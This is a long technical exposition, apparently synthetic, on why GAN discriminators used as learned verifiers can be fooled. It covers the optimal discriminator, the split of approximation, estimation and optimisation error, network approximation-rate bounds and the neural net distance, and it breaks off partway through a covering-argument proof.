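# Approximation error and adversarial fooling of discriminator networks used as verifiers

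## Discriminators, verifiers and the function being checked

A discriminator is a neural network that takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns a score meant to be high if the input is genuine and low if a machine generated it. Discriminators began as one half of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for training generators of synthetic data. People have since used their scores for other purposes, including deciding which inputs to accept. A verifier is any procedure whose output determines whether an input is accepted, so a discriminator with a cut-off score is a verifier learned from data.

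Learned verifiers make mistakes, some of them because the network is too small. A network with a fixed number of units can represent only some functions. If the correct rule is not among them, some error remains however long training runs, and this is called approximation error. A verifier's mistakes matter more when an attacker, an optimisation algorithm or a generator searches for invalid inputs that score well, which are called adversarial inputs. Approximation error may not fully explain why these searches succeed, because the standard way of training a discriminator, whatever its size, aims at something other than validity.

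### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator G takes a vector of random noise z and turns it into a synthetic sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or synthetic, and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that x came from the real data. A single quantity governs the training of both:

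J(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real samples and the second over noise. J is high when D scores real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training adjusts D to raise J and G to lower it, so the full problem is to minimise over G the maximum of J over D. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors and pass them through G to get synthetic samples. Draw an equal number of real samples.
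2. Estimate J on this batch and move D's weights a small step in the direction that raises it. Steps 1 and 2 may repeat several times before the round goes on; Goodfellow and colleagues did them once, the cheapest choice.
3. Draw fresh noise and move G's weights a small step in the direction that lowers log(1 − D(G(z))). D's weights stay put during this step, but the gradient passes through D on its way to G, so D's own sensitivity to its input determines how the synthetic samples change.

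The alternation is a compromise, because training D to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make D overfit. With small alternating steps, D stays close to its best response as long as G changes slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the third step in practice. Early on, D rejects the crude samples so confidently that log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives G little gradient to learn from. They suggest maximising log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and a stronger early gradient. In both versions, the third step is a search for inputs that D scores more highly.

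### What a verifier should compute

The true verification function, V, equals 1 on every valid input and 0 on every other input. The meaning of "valid" depends on the task. A valid input might be a proof without gaps or a photograph that a camera actually took. V is seldom available as a runnable program, so people train substitutes for it.

A discriminator D can be used as a verifier by accepting x whenever D(x) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ. A false acceptance is an input that passes although V(x) = 0, and a false rejection is an input that fails although V(x) = 1. The false-acceptance rate is the share of invalid inputs that pass, so it is defined only for a given distribution of invalid inputs. With the same threshold, a network could accept one in a hundred invalid inputs that occur by chance and nearly all of those an attacker selects. Raising τ never increases the false-acceptance rate,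 but it leads to more false rejections. If an invalid input scores as high as the highest-scoring valid ones, any threshold that rejects it also rejects every valid input.

Suppose for the moment that the trainer has examples labelled by V itself. Let R(f) be the expected loss of a function f on such examples. Let f_F be the best function that the network design can represent, f_n the representable function with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and f_out the function that training actually returns. Then the excess loss over V splits into three parts:

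R(f_out) − R(V) = (R(f_F) − R(V)) + (R(f_n) − R(f_F)) + (R(f_out) − R(f_n))

The first bracket is the approximation error, the distance between V and the nearest function the design can represent. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from training that stops short of the best available weights. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) gives the terms in this form, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same division but calls the second term "statistical error". For the split between approximation and estimation error, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cites a 2008 paper by Bottou and Bousquet, who already called it well known.

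More data reduces the estimation error and better training reduces the optimisation error, but only a richer design reduces the approximation error. However, *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes that enlarging the class of functions in this way can raise the estimation error through overfitting. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), when computing time is fixed, a more exact optimisation may require fewer examples or a simpler family of functions. A verifier's failure on some input is therefore not enough to identify which of the three errors caused it. R is also an average, so it can be small even when the verifier is badly wrong on a particular input.

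### The optimal discriminator is a different function

A GAN's training labels record only whether each sample came from the dataset or the generator, and none come from V. What, then, would a discriminator compute if all three errors were zero?

Let p_real and p_gen be the probability densities of real and generated samples, and hold the generator fixed. The objective becomes an integral over all inputs of

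p_real(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)).

If D may be any function whatever, its value at one input places no restriction on its value at another, so the maximum of the integral comes from maximising this expression separately at each x. Put a = p_real(x), b = p_gen(x) and y = D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. Hence the result that Goodfellow and colleagues prove as their first proposition:

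D∗(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

D∗(x) is the probability that x is real, given that x comes from an even mixture of the two sources. Substituting D∗ into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and D∗ then equals 1/2 wherever there is data.

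Three inputs with made-up densities show how much D∗ differs from V. A is a common valid input, B is a rare valid input, and C is an invalid input that never occurs in the data. Other inputs account for the rest of the probability.

| Input | V | p_real | p_gen, early | D∗, early | p_gen, matched | D∗, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
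| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | any value |

Early in training, with a threshold of 0.5, the optimal discriminator correctly accepts A and rejects C. It also rejects B, which is valid, because the generator overproduces it. Every entry for D∗ changes between the early and matched columns because D∗ depends on the current generator, while V stays the same. Once the generator matches the data, D∗ gives both A and B an uninformative 1/2.

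Row C is the worrying one for anyone who wants a verifier. While the generator still produces C, D∗ gives it a score of 0. Once the generator stops, both densities at C are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the value of D(C) no longer affects the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined where neither distribution puts mass. A real network still returns some number there, which depends on its architecture, its starting weights and whatever it learned elsewhere.

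D∗ and V agree if the real data cover every valid input and no invalid one, and the generated samples cover every invalid input and no valid one. D∗ is then 1 on the valid inputs and 0 on the rest. Someone training an ordinary classifier can try to approach this case by picking the negative examples by hand. GAN training moves away from it, because the generator produces fewer invalid samples for the discriminator to train on as it improves.

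No trained GAN reaches the ideal equilibrium. When the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) observes that trained discriminators do not settle at 1/2 everywhere and can even be used to rate other trained generators. A discriminator at the end of training therefore still carries information about how the generator differs from the data, which may or may not overlap with validity.

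A network of fixed size also differs from D∗. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, restate a theorem of Biau and colleagues. Suppose that for every generator the design can represent some discriminator within ε of D∗ at all inputs. Then, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the trained generator's divergence from the data exceeds that of the best available generator by an amount of order ε² + 1/√n in expectation. Increasing the sample size n shrinks only the second term. The gap between a GAN discriminator and V therefore has two parts. The first is the distance from the network to D∗, where the three-way split of error applies. The second is the distance from D∗ to V, which would remain even if the network were infinitely large and perfectly trained.

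### Telling apart and checking

The second layer reflects a difference between two tasks, discrimination and verification. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalise this difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, which criticises multiple-choice tests of language models. They define two oracles, imaginary procedures that never err. A discrimination oracle receives a question and a list of candidate answers, one of them correct, and returns the correct one. A verification oracle receives a question and a single response, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not.

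A verification oracle can solve discrimination by checking each candidate and returning the one that gets a 1, so verification is at least as hard as discrimination. Even a perfect discrimination oracle does not solve verification, because discrimination guarantees that a correct answer is on the list, while the only response given to a verifier may be wrong. Adding other candidates to the list does not help unless one of them is known to be correct.

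The argument is about perfect oracles and leaves open how large the difference is for real models. Chandak and colleagues provide some measurements from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which they fine-tuned to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. On held-out items it reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing between two options would give 50%. It reached 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with a chance level of 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Some of the cues are shallow. In one chemistry problem, the correct option is the only one of ten without a unit of measurement. A model that relies on this cue can tell the right answer from the wrong ones but can't check an answer given on its own.

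They also compared how well models of several sizes choose an option and how well they judge each option separately. Choosing was significantly easier, partly because a model got credit for verification only if it judged every option for a question correctly, which is stricter than having to pick one. In a comparison that avoids this problem, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with the true correctness of a model's free-form answers to hard problems from the MATH benchmark, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave undeserved credit. Having the model judge each option separately scored 0.43.

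A GAN discriminator resembles a discrimination oracle in what its training rewards, although it scores one sample at a time, without an accompanying list. Chandak and colleagues point out that the accuracy of their question-blind classifier gives a lower bound on how separable the right options are from the wrong ones as statistical populations. A GAN discriminator is likewise trained only to separate two populations, so it can use any feature that does this, even one unrelated to validity. This holds even when V is simple. Suppose the real data are odd numbers, and the generator has so far produced only numbers that end in 2. A network that rejects only numbers ending in 2 separates the two sources perfectly, but it also accepts 4, which is even.

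### Where discriminator scores decide

A discriminator used as a filter stays closest to its training when it screens its own GAN's output. The formula for D∗ implies that D∗/(1 − D∗) equals p_real/p_gen, the ratio of the two densities. Azadi and colleagues' method, discriminator rejection sampling, uses this ratio to correct the generator's distribution after training. It accepts each generated sample with probability equal to the sample's ratio divided by M, the largest ratio anywhere. In the table above, early in training, the ratio is 4 at A and 1/4 at B. If 4 is the maximum, the filter keeps every A and one B in sixteen. This changes the proportion of A's to B's from 1 to 2 to 8 to 1, which matches the real data. A plain threshold would have discarded B altogether, which is why Azadi and colleagues reject that simpler rule.

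The exact result needs the true D∗, a known M, and a generator that covers everything in the data. They acknowledge that none of these conditions holds on a large dataset. When they estimated M from 10,000 samples, 98.9% of samples had less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance, so they added a constant to raise the acceptance rate. On a synthetic problem with 25 clusters of points, filtering raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing clusters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised the Inception Score of their best generator from 62.36 to 76.08. That score rewards images that a pre-trained classifier assigns confidently to a wide range of categories, so the classifier's output is used in place of V to evaluate the discriminator's choices. They justify using an approximate D on the empirical grounds that it seems to work.

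Filtering samples with a discriminator has worked less well for text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) describes a similar filter, in which a discriminator trained on the output of a fixed generator accepts sentences that score above a threshold. A stricter threshold should raise quality and reduce diversity, but the filter could not improve the trade-off between the two, and the paper advises against using it to obtain high-quality samples. Even where filtering helps, it discards many samples and can only choose among those the generator already produces. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives this limitation as its reason for modifying samples instead.

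Anomaly detection is a harder task for the discriminator, because the inputs no longer come from the generator. The method is to train a GAN on normal data and treat a low D(x) as a sign of an anomaly; *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) gives the score as 1 − D(x). Recent systems tend to combine this score with other evidence. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector, adds an inverted discriminator score to a measure of how badly the generator reconstructs the input. It sets its threshold on labelled benign and malicious samples and applies it unchanged to new test data.

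Haloui and colleagues doubt that the discriminator alone is suited to detecting outliers. They quote the originator of GANs, who warned that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things", because it compares the data with one specific alternative, the generator. Their experiments used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The critic looked useful for spotting outliers among points in a plane. They then trained a GAN on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 9 and tested the critic on images of zeros, which it failed to separate from the other digits. They suspect it failed because the images have 784 dimensions, while the points have 2. A score based on how well the generator could reconstruct each image did much better on the same task, with an area under the precision–recall curve of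 97%.

*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) defends the practice. A real dataset is a finite set of points, and the generator spreads a continuous distribution around them, so the two never match exactly. According to the paper, the discriminator at convergence therefore gives high values to the training samples and low values to samples far from them, rather than a constant 1/2. This is a fair reply to the argument from equilibrium, but it doesn't change the row for C. The low values far from the data depend on the generator having produced something similar to the anomaly, and the critic's scores for the zeros did not fall as hoped.

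In imitation learning, the discriminator's score becomes a reward. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) replaces the generator with a policy, a rule by which an agent chooses actions, and trains a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes one common reward for taking action a in state s, −ln(1 − D(s, a)), which grows without limit as D approaches 1. The discriminator here is co-trained, meaning its weights are updated as the agent improves, whereas a frozen verifier keeps the same weights while outputs are optimised against it. Even with these updates, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that the learned reward might not correspond to the task's true reward.

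## Approximation error in a network of fixed size

To isolate the approximation error, suppose that V labels the training examples, that there are unlimited examples, and that training always finds the best weights. Whether any error remains then depends on V, the functions the network can represent, and how one measures the distance between two functions.

### When the gap is positive

Fix a network design: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the function that each unit applies. Let F be the set of functions that the design computes as its weights run through all permitted values. The gap between the design and V is

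gap(F, V) = inf over f in F of ‖f − V‖

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns the difference between two functions into a single number. "Inf" is the smallest distance that functions in F reach or come arbitrarily close to. If the loss is squared error and the norm is the root-mean-square difference over the input distribution, the approximation error in the earlier three-way split is the square of this distance.

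The gap is positive exactly when V lies outside the closure of F, which consists of the functions in F and those that members of F can approximate arbitrarily closely. If the gap is zero, F contains a function within 1/10 of V, one within 1/100, and so on, so V is in the closure. If the gap is positive, no function in F is closer to V than the gap, so V is outside the closure. When V is in the closure but not in F, the gap is zero even though no setting of the weights reproduces V.

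The gap can be zero even for a network with a finite number of units. A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some level and 0 otherwise. If the valid inputs are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary, a single threshold unit computes V without error in any number of dimensions.

A positive gap arises when V has more detail than the design can represent. For example, a network may have one input and one hidden layer of m rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's graph then consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces, each of which crosses the acceptance threshold at most once, so its decision switches between accept and reject at most m + 1 times. If V switches m + 2 times, the network would have to switch at least that often to be right somewhere in each of V's intervals. It is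 therefore wrong throughout at least one interval, whatever its weights. With a threshold of 1/2, its score is off by at least 1/2 all along that interval, so the integrated error is at least half the length of V's shortest interval.

This is consistent with the universal approximation theorems. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* recounts that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any precision, provided that their units are of a suitable kind. The function and the tolerance are chosen first, and the theorem then guarantees that a large enough network exists. In the example above, a network with enough units can approximate any particular V, but for every fixed m there is another V that switches too often. The theorems also give no rate, so they don't specify how large the network has to be. And they concern continuous functions,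 whereas V jumps from 0 to 1 wherever valid and invalid inputs meet.

### The choice of norm

The jump makes the choice of norm important. Suppose that D is continuous and that V jumps at some point x₀, with both valid and invalid inputs arbitrarily close to x₀. D scores all inputs near x₀ at nearly D(x₀), so its error is about D(x₀) on the invalid ones and about 1 − D(x₀) on the valid ones. These two values sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The worst-case error of a continuous D is therefore at least 1/2, however large the network.

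Other measures of the same network can look much better. Let V accept a number x if x ≤ 1/2 and reject it otherwise, and let the discriminator be a single sigmoid unit,

D(x) = sigmoid(k(1/2 − x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(1/2 − x)))

where k sets how steeply the score falls. At a distance t from the jump, on either side, the error is 1/(1 + exp(kt)). Integrating over t from 0 to infinity gives ln 2/k for each side, or 2 ln 2/k in total. A threshold of 1/2 accepts x exactly when x ≤ 1/2, which is what V does.

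| k | Steepest slope of D | Worst-case error | Integrated error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.139 | none |
| 100 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.0139 | none |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.00139 | none |

For this one-unit design, the gap is 1/2 in the worst-case norm and 0 in the integrated norm, and the thresholded decision has no error. The integrated gap of 0 is the borderline case described above, because no finite k reaches it. A claim that a discriminator "must" have approximation error is therefore incomplete without the norm. For a verifier, only wrong decisions matter, and a worst-case error of 1/2 in the score need not cause any.

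Some GANs deliberately limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If this constant is at most K, the integrated gap at the jump is smallest when D descends in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/K. The two triangles between this line and V have a total area of 1/(4K). So the integrated gap is positive for every network that obeys the limit, including infinitely large ones, although the decision can still be right everywhere.

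### A disc and a polygon

In the next example, the network makes real decision errors. V accepts the points of the plane in a disc of radius 1. The network has n threshold units, each of which tests whether a point is on the inner side of a straight line, and an output unit that accepts only if all n tests pass. It therefore accepts a polygon with at most n sides. A limit of such polygons is also a polygon with at most n sides, so the disc is outside the closure and the gap in area is positive for every n.

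Suppose the n lines are tangent to the circle at equally spaced points. The polygon then contains the whole disc. The polygon has area n tan(π/n), while the disc has area π, and the polygon's corners lie 1/cos(π/n) from the centre.

| Sides n | Invalid share of the accepted area | Distance of corners outside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2% | 8.2% of the radius |
| 32 | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| 128 | 0.020% | 0.030% |

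Both errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n², but at the same n, a random test and a deliberate search find different things. With eight sides, about one accepted point in 30,000 lies more than 8% outside the circle, so random sampling would seldom find one. A search for the accepted point farthest from the centre always ends at a corner, because that is where the polygon extends farthest. The share of bad points hardly matters to this search, since it can succeed if even one exists.

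A positive gap does not always produce false acceptances. If the same eight lines move inwards until the corners touch the circle, the network accepts no invalid points but rejects about 10% of the disc. A network with a positive gap must disagree with V somewhere, and the placement of the boundary determines whether it makes false acceptances, false rejections or both. In this example, a designer who can tolerate the false rejections can leave no false acceptances for a search to find.

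### How fast the gap shrinks

The polygon improves quickly because the disc has only two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the counterpart of a square around a disc is a cube with 200 faces around a ball, and its corners are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Theorems on approximation rates describe this dependence on dimension for whole classes of functions. The simplest class contains the functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Error Bounds for Bidirectional GANs*, quote a result of Shen and colleagues for such functions on a d-dimensional cube that extends a distance R either side of the origin. A ReLU network of width W (units per layer) and depth L (number of layers) can approximate any of them with a worst-case error of order

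√d · R · (WL)^(−2/d)

The exponent in the error bound comes from dividing a d-dimensional cube of side 1 into N^d cells of side 1/N. Within one cell, a Lipschitz function changes by at most a multiple of 1/N, so storing one value per cell gives an error of that order. A network of width W and depth L can encode the values for about (WL)² cells. Setting N^d equal to (WL)² gives N = (WL)^(2/d), so the error bound is proportional to (WL)^(−2/d). In two dimensions, doubling WL halves the bound. In 100 dimensions, the exponent is −1/50, so halving the bound requires multiplying WL by 2^50, or about 10^15.

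Smoother functions are easier to approximate. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) uses Hölder classes, which grade smoothness by a number β. This number is the sum of a whole number s and a remainder r that is greater than 0 and at most 1. A function is in the class if it and its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size, and its derivatives of order s differ between any two points by at most the distance between those points raised to the power r. With β = 1, the class contains the functions that stay between −1 and 1 and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The worst-case error scales as (WL)^(−2β/d), apart from logarithmic factors, so it shrinks at the same rate for β = 2 in 100 dimensions as for β = 1 in 50.

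The constants in these bounds are large. For β = 1, the lemma of Huang and colleagues multiplies 1/N by 6d, which is 600 in 100 dimensions. A network that outputs 0 everywhere already has an error of at most 1 on this class. The lemma improves on this only when N exceeds 600, which means a WL of roughly 10^139. For any network anyone could build, the bound gives no information about how good the approximation is.

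### Lower bounds

An upper bound alone can't show that small networks fail, since some cleverer arrangement of weights might beat it. Yang (2022), in *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*, supplies a lower bound for the same classes: no design of width W and depth L can approximate all of their members with an error below the order of

(W²L² log(WL))^(−β/d)

This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* also credits Shen and colleagues with improving the upper bound by a logarithmic factor when β is at most 1, and with proving that the rate is optimal in width and in depth separately.

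The lower bound follows from a counting argument. The pseudo-dimension of a set of functions is the largest number of points on which the set can produce every possible pattern of "above" and "below", relative to some chosen level at each point. For ReLU networks it is at most of order W²L² log(WL). If the cube is divided into N^d cells, each with a small bump pointing up or down, there are 2^(N^d) ways to choose the directions. A function of smoothness β can have bumps of height proportional to N^(−β). A network that approximates one of these functions to within less than the height of a bump must have the right sign at the centre of every cell. An architecture that can do this for all of the functions produces every pattern on N^d points, so its pseudo-dimension is at least N^d. If the architecture is too small for that, there is at least one function that it cannot approximate this closely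 with any choice of weights.

For each network size, there is some function with smoothness β that no network of that size can approximate with error below the lower bound. That function need not be the V that a particular verifier is meant to compute, so the lower bound doesn't prove that a given discriminator has a large gap. The upper bound doesn't prove that the gap is small either.

Yang also explains why two approximation rates seem to conflict. Yarotsky's earlier construction, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* reports it, approximates functions with s bounded derivatives at a rate of U^(−s/d) for a network with U weights, up to logarithmic factors. Very deep networks of fixed width can reach U^(−2β/d). The slower rate is the best possible if the weights have to change continuously as the target function changes, and the faster construction breaks this condition. In 100 dimensions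 with s = β = 1, halving the error takes about 2^100 times as many weights if they have to change continuously and about 2^50 times as many if they don't. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

### Targets that jump

A verifier's target takes only the values 0 and 1, so it belongs to none of these smooth classes if valid and invalid inputs meet. The counting argument still works when applied to the boundary between them. Suppose the valid inputs in a d-dimensional cube are those below a surface that has one height above each point of a (d − 1)-dimensional base. Divide the base into N^(d−1) cells, and let the surface either rise or dip in each cell by an amount proportional to N^(−β). The point at the surface's average height above the centre of each cell is then valid if the surface rises there and invalid if it dips.

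A design that decides all the marked points correctly for every such surface can produce every pattern of accept and reject on N^(d−1) points. If its pseudo-dimension is smaller than N^(d−1), there is some surface for which every setting of the weights misclassifies at least one marked point, and that point's vertical distance from the surface is proportional to N^(−β). Changing the score's steepness can't remove these errors, because the decision itself is wrong. Having d − 1 dimensions instead of d helps little when d is 100. If β = 1, halving the distance multiplies the required WL by 2^49.5, ignoring logarithms.

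The optimal GAN discriminator D∗ can also be discontinuous, even when the real data have a smooth density. *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (Drygala, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator whose samples cover only part of the region that the real data fill. D∗ is the usual ratio of densities, strictly less than 1, where real and generated samples overlap, and it equals 1 where only real data occur. It jumps at the edge of the generator's range.

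They construct a ReLU discriminator that comes close to D∗ as follows.

1. Lay a grid with spacing 1/N over the unit cube and record the value of D∗ at each grid point, with a fixed substitute value for any point that falls exactly on the edge.
2. Blend the recorded values into a continuous function. Away from the edge, every value that enters the blend comes from the same side, so the error is at most a multiple of 1/N. Within √d/N of the edge, values from both sides mix and there is no such guarantee.
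3. Approximate the blend with a ReLU network, then clip its output so that it stays a little above 0 and a little below 1, which keeps the logarithms in the GAN objective finite.

The band around the edge becomes thinner as N grows, and a bound on its volume shows that its effect on the average objective vanishes. One architecture is enough for every generator in the class considered. As with the sigmoid, the average error goes to zero but the worst-case error does not. This is sufficient for GAN training, because the objective is an average, but a verifier could still make wrong decisions in the band. The band is also not necessarily thin. In 100 dimensions, √d/N is 10/N, which is less than the side of the cube only when N exceeds 10, and the grid then has more than 10^100 points.

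### Discriminator approximation error in GAN theory

Theoretical papers on GANs often include a term for discriminator approximation error, but it does not measure the distance to V. It measures how well the discriminators stand in for a richer set of test functions, H, that the theorist uses to compare distributions. For two distributions μ and ν, let d_H(μ, ν) be the largest difference between the average of h under μ and its average under ν, for any h in H. If the discriminators F take the place of H, this becomes d_F, the neural net distance. The discriminator approximation error is

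E(H, F) = sup over h in H of inf over f in F of ‖h − f‖

in the worst-case norm, where "sup" picks out the function in H that the discriminators approximate least well.

Liu and colleagues prove that d_H exceeds d_F by at most 2E(H, F). They choose a test function h that attains d_H, or nearly does, and a discriminator f within E(H, F) of h, or nearly so. Replacing h with f changes the averages under μ and ν by at most E(H, F) each, and the difference between the two averages of f is at most d_F. GAN training can reduce only d_F, so the inequality limits how far the generated distribution may still be from the data under the stricter distance d_H. Two distributions can be close in d_F but far apart in d_H when E(H, F) is large.

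Huang and colleagues use the same idea to derive a full error bound. The distance d_H between the data distribution and the trained generator's output is at most the sum of the optimisation error, twice the discriminator approximation error, the generator approximation error, and a sampling error. They then choose network sizes for n training samples. A generator whose squared width times depth is of order n has zero approximation error, because it only has to reproduce n points. A discriminator whose width times depth is of order √n, times a logarithmic factor, reduces its term to n^(−β/d), which is no larger than the sampling error. The discriminator therefore has to grow with the dataset, because if its size is fixed, its term in the bound stays the same however many samples are added.

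The proof also needs a limit on the discriminator's steepness, because without one the discriminator could magnify tiny differences between the generator's output and the sample points. Huang and colleagues show that, for β = 1 and a fixed depth, the Lipschitz constant of their network is at most of order W², up to logarithms, which is about n log² n at the size they choose. The test functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound allows a network to be uniformly close to its target and still rise and fall much more steeply over short distances. This is only an upper bound for one construction, and other networks with the same accuracy may be less steep.

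In practice, as they point out, the Lipschitz condition may be hard to satisfy. The original Wasserstein GAN enforced it by clipping the weights, and Yang's results show what limits on the weights can cost. If a norm constraint K restricts the weights, the error over a Hölder class with β < d/2 is at least of order

(K√L)^(−2β/(d − 2β))

Width does not appear in this lower bound, so adding units to each layer can't push the error below it. In 100 dimensions with β = 1, halving the bound requires multiplying K√L by 2^49. The number of parameters can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the gap for a discriminator with constrained weights.

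The choice of H affects all of these results. Birrell (2024), in *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*, observes that H can always be the set of discriminators itself, which makes the discriminator approximation error zero but weakens the comparison between the two distributions. The discriminator approximation error in a GAN paper can therefore be zero even when the gap to V is large.

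### Structure that avoids the worst case

The worst cases above are functions with independent detail in every cell of a high-dimensional grid. Many verification tasks have more structure, and several kinds of structure reduce the network size needed.

A margin between valid and invalid inputs removes the jump in the target function, because no inputs lie in the gap. Suppose every invalid input is at least a distance δ from every valid one, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest valid input. The function max(0, 1 − d(x)/δ) then equals 1 on all valid inputs and 0 on all invalid ones, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/δ. The universal approximation theorems apply to this function, and any network within less than 1/2 of it makes no wrong decisions at a threshold of 1/2. The approximation error still depends on the input dimension, and the margin has to hold for every input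 that someone might submit, which is a stronger condition than a margin in the training data.

V is easier still to approximate if it breaks up into small checks. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates and is valid if it passes 50 checks, each involving two coordinates. Each check has a continuous score with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and the overall score is the lowest of the 50. A separate small network can approximate each check, with an error that scales as (WL)^(−1) because its input has two dimensions. ReLU units can compute the minimum of the scores exactly, so the error in the overall score is no larger than the largest error in any individual score. Halving the error therefore requires doubling WL, rather than multiplying it by 2^50. A checker that goes through a proof line by line has this form if each line depends on only a few others.

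A third exception covers functions whose Fourier transform, their breakdown into waves, puts little enough weight on high frequencies. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* cites a theorem by Barron that the root-mean-square error for these functions falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons, whatever the dimension, so quadrupling the neurons halves the error. The usual form of the condition rules out functions with jumps, so a verifier would also need a margin. The theorem bounds only the average error, so the network could still be badly wrong on a few inputs.

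Finally, real data such as images often lie close to a set of much lower dimension than the space that contains them. Huang and colleagues show that a GAN can then learn from fewer samples. If the data have d∗ effective dimensions, the error falls as n^(−β/d∗) instead of n^(−β/d), up to logarithms and as long as the sampling error does not dominate. With β = 1, d = 100 and d∗ = 10, halving the error takes about 2^10 times as many samples instead of 2^100. But the discriminator's approximation rate in their theorem still depends on d, so halving its error still multiplies WL by 2^50. The rate depends on d because their analysis requires the approximation to hold wherever any generator in the class might place a sample, and a generator can place samples outside the low-dimensional set, as can anyone who submits inputs to a verifier.

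## Generated distributions that a bounded discriminator cannot tell from real data

GAN training can at best produce a generator whose output no discriminator of the chosen design can tell from real data. If the discriminators are limited in size, the distribution of that output can still be far from the real one.

### Neural net distance

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, introduced the neural net distance d_F used above. They define it for discriminators with p weights and scores between 0 and 1, and they assume that F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D. In symbols,

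d_F(μ, ν) = sup over D in F of |E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]|

The Wasserstein GAN minimises this quantity in practice. Other GANs need a more general form, in which a concave function φ rescales the scores:

d_{F,φ}(μ, ν) = sup over D in F of (E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))]) − 2φ(1/2)

The last term subtracts the value a discriminator gets by outputting 1/2 on every input. Setting φ(t) = t gives back the first formula, and φ(t) = log t gives the original GAN objective up to a constant.

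The choice of F determines which differences between μ and ν the distance d_F can detect. If F contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, d_F is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn μ into ν. Suppose instead that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and F contains only straight lines, D(x) = a + bx. Let μ be spread evenly over the interval and let ν put all its probability at 1/2. Both have a mean of 1/2, so every D in F has the same average under both, and d_F is 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1/4.

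### A finite sample that passes for the whole distribution

Straight lines are an extreme case, but Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for any design with p weights. Draw m points from the real distribution μ, and let μ̂ be the distribution that gives each of them probability 1/m. A generator that can output only these m points produces μ̂. According to their Corollary 3.2, there is a constant c such that if

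m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

then d_{F,φ}(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−p). Here φ takes values between −Δ and Δ and has Lipschitz constant L_φ, and L limits how fast a discriminator's output changes as its weights change. Apart from constants and logarithms, p/ε² points are enough.

The proof is a covering argument. For φ(t) = t, a slightly simplified version goes as follows.

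1. Fix one discriminator. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, applies. The probability that its average over m random points misses its average under μ by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2).
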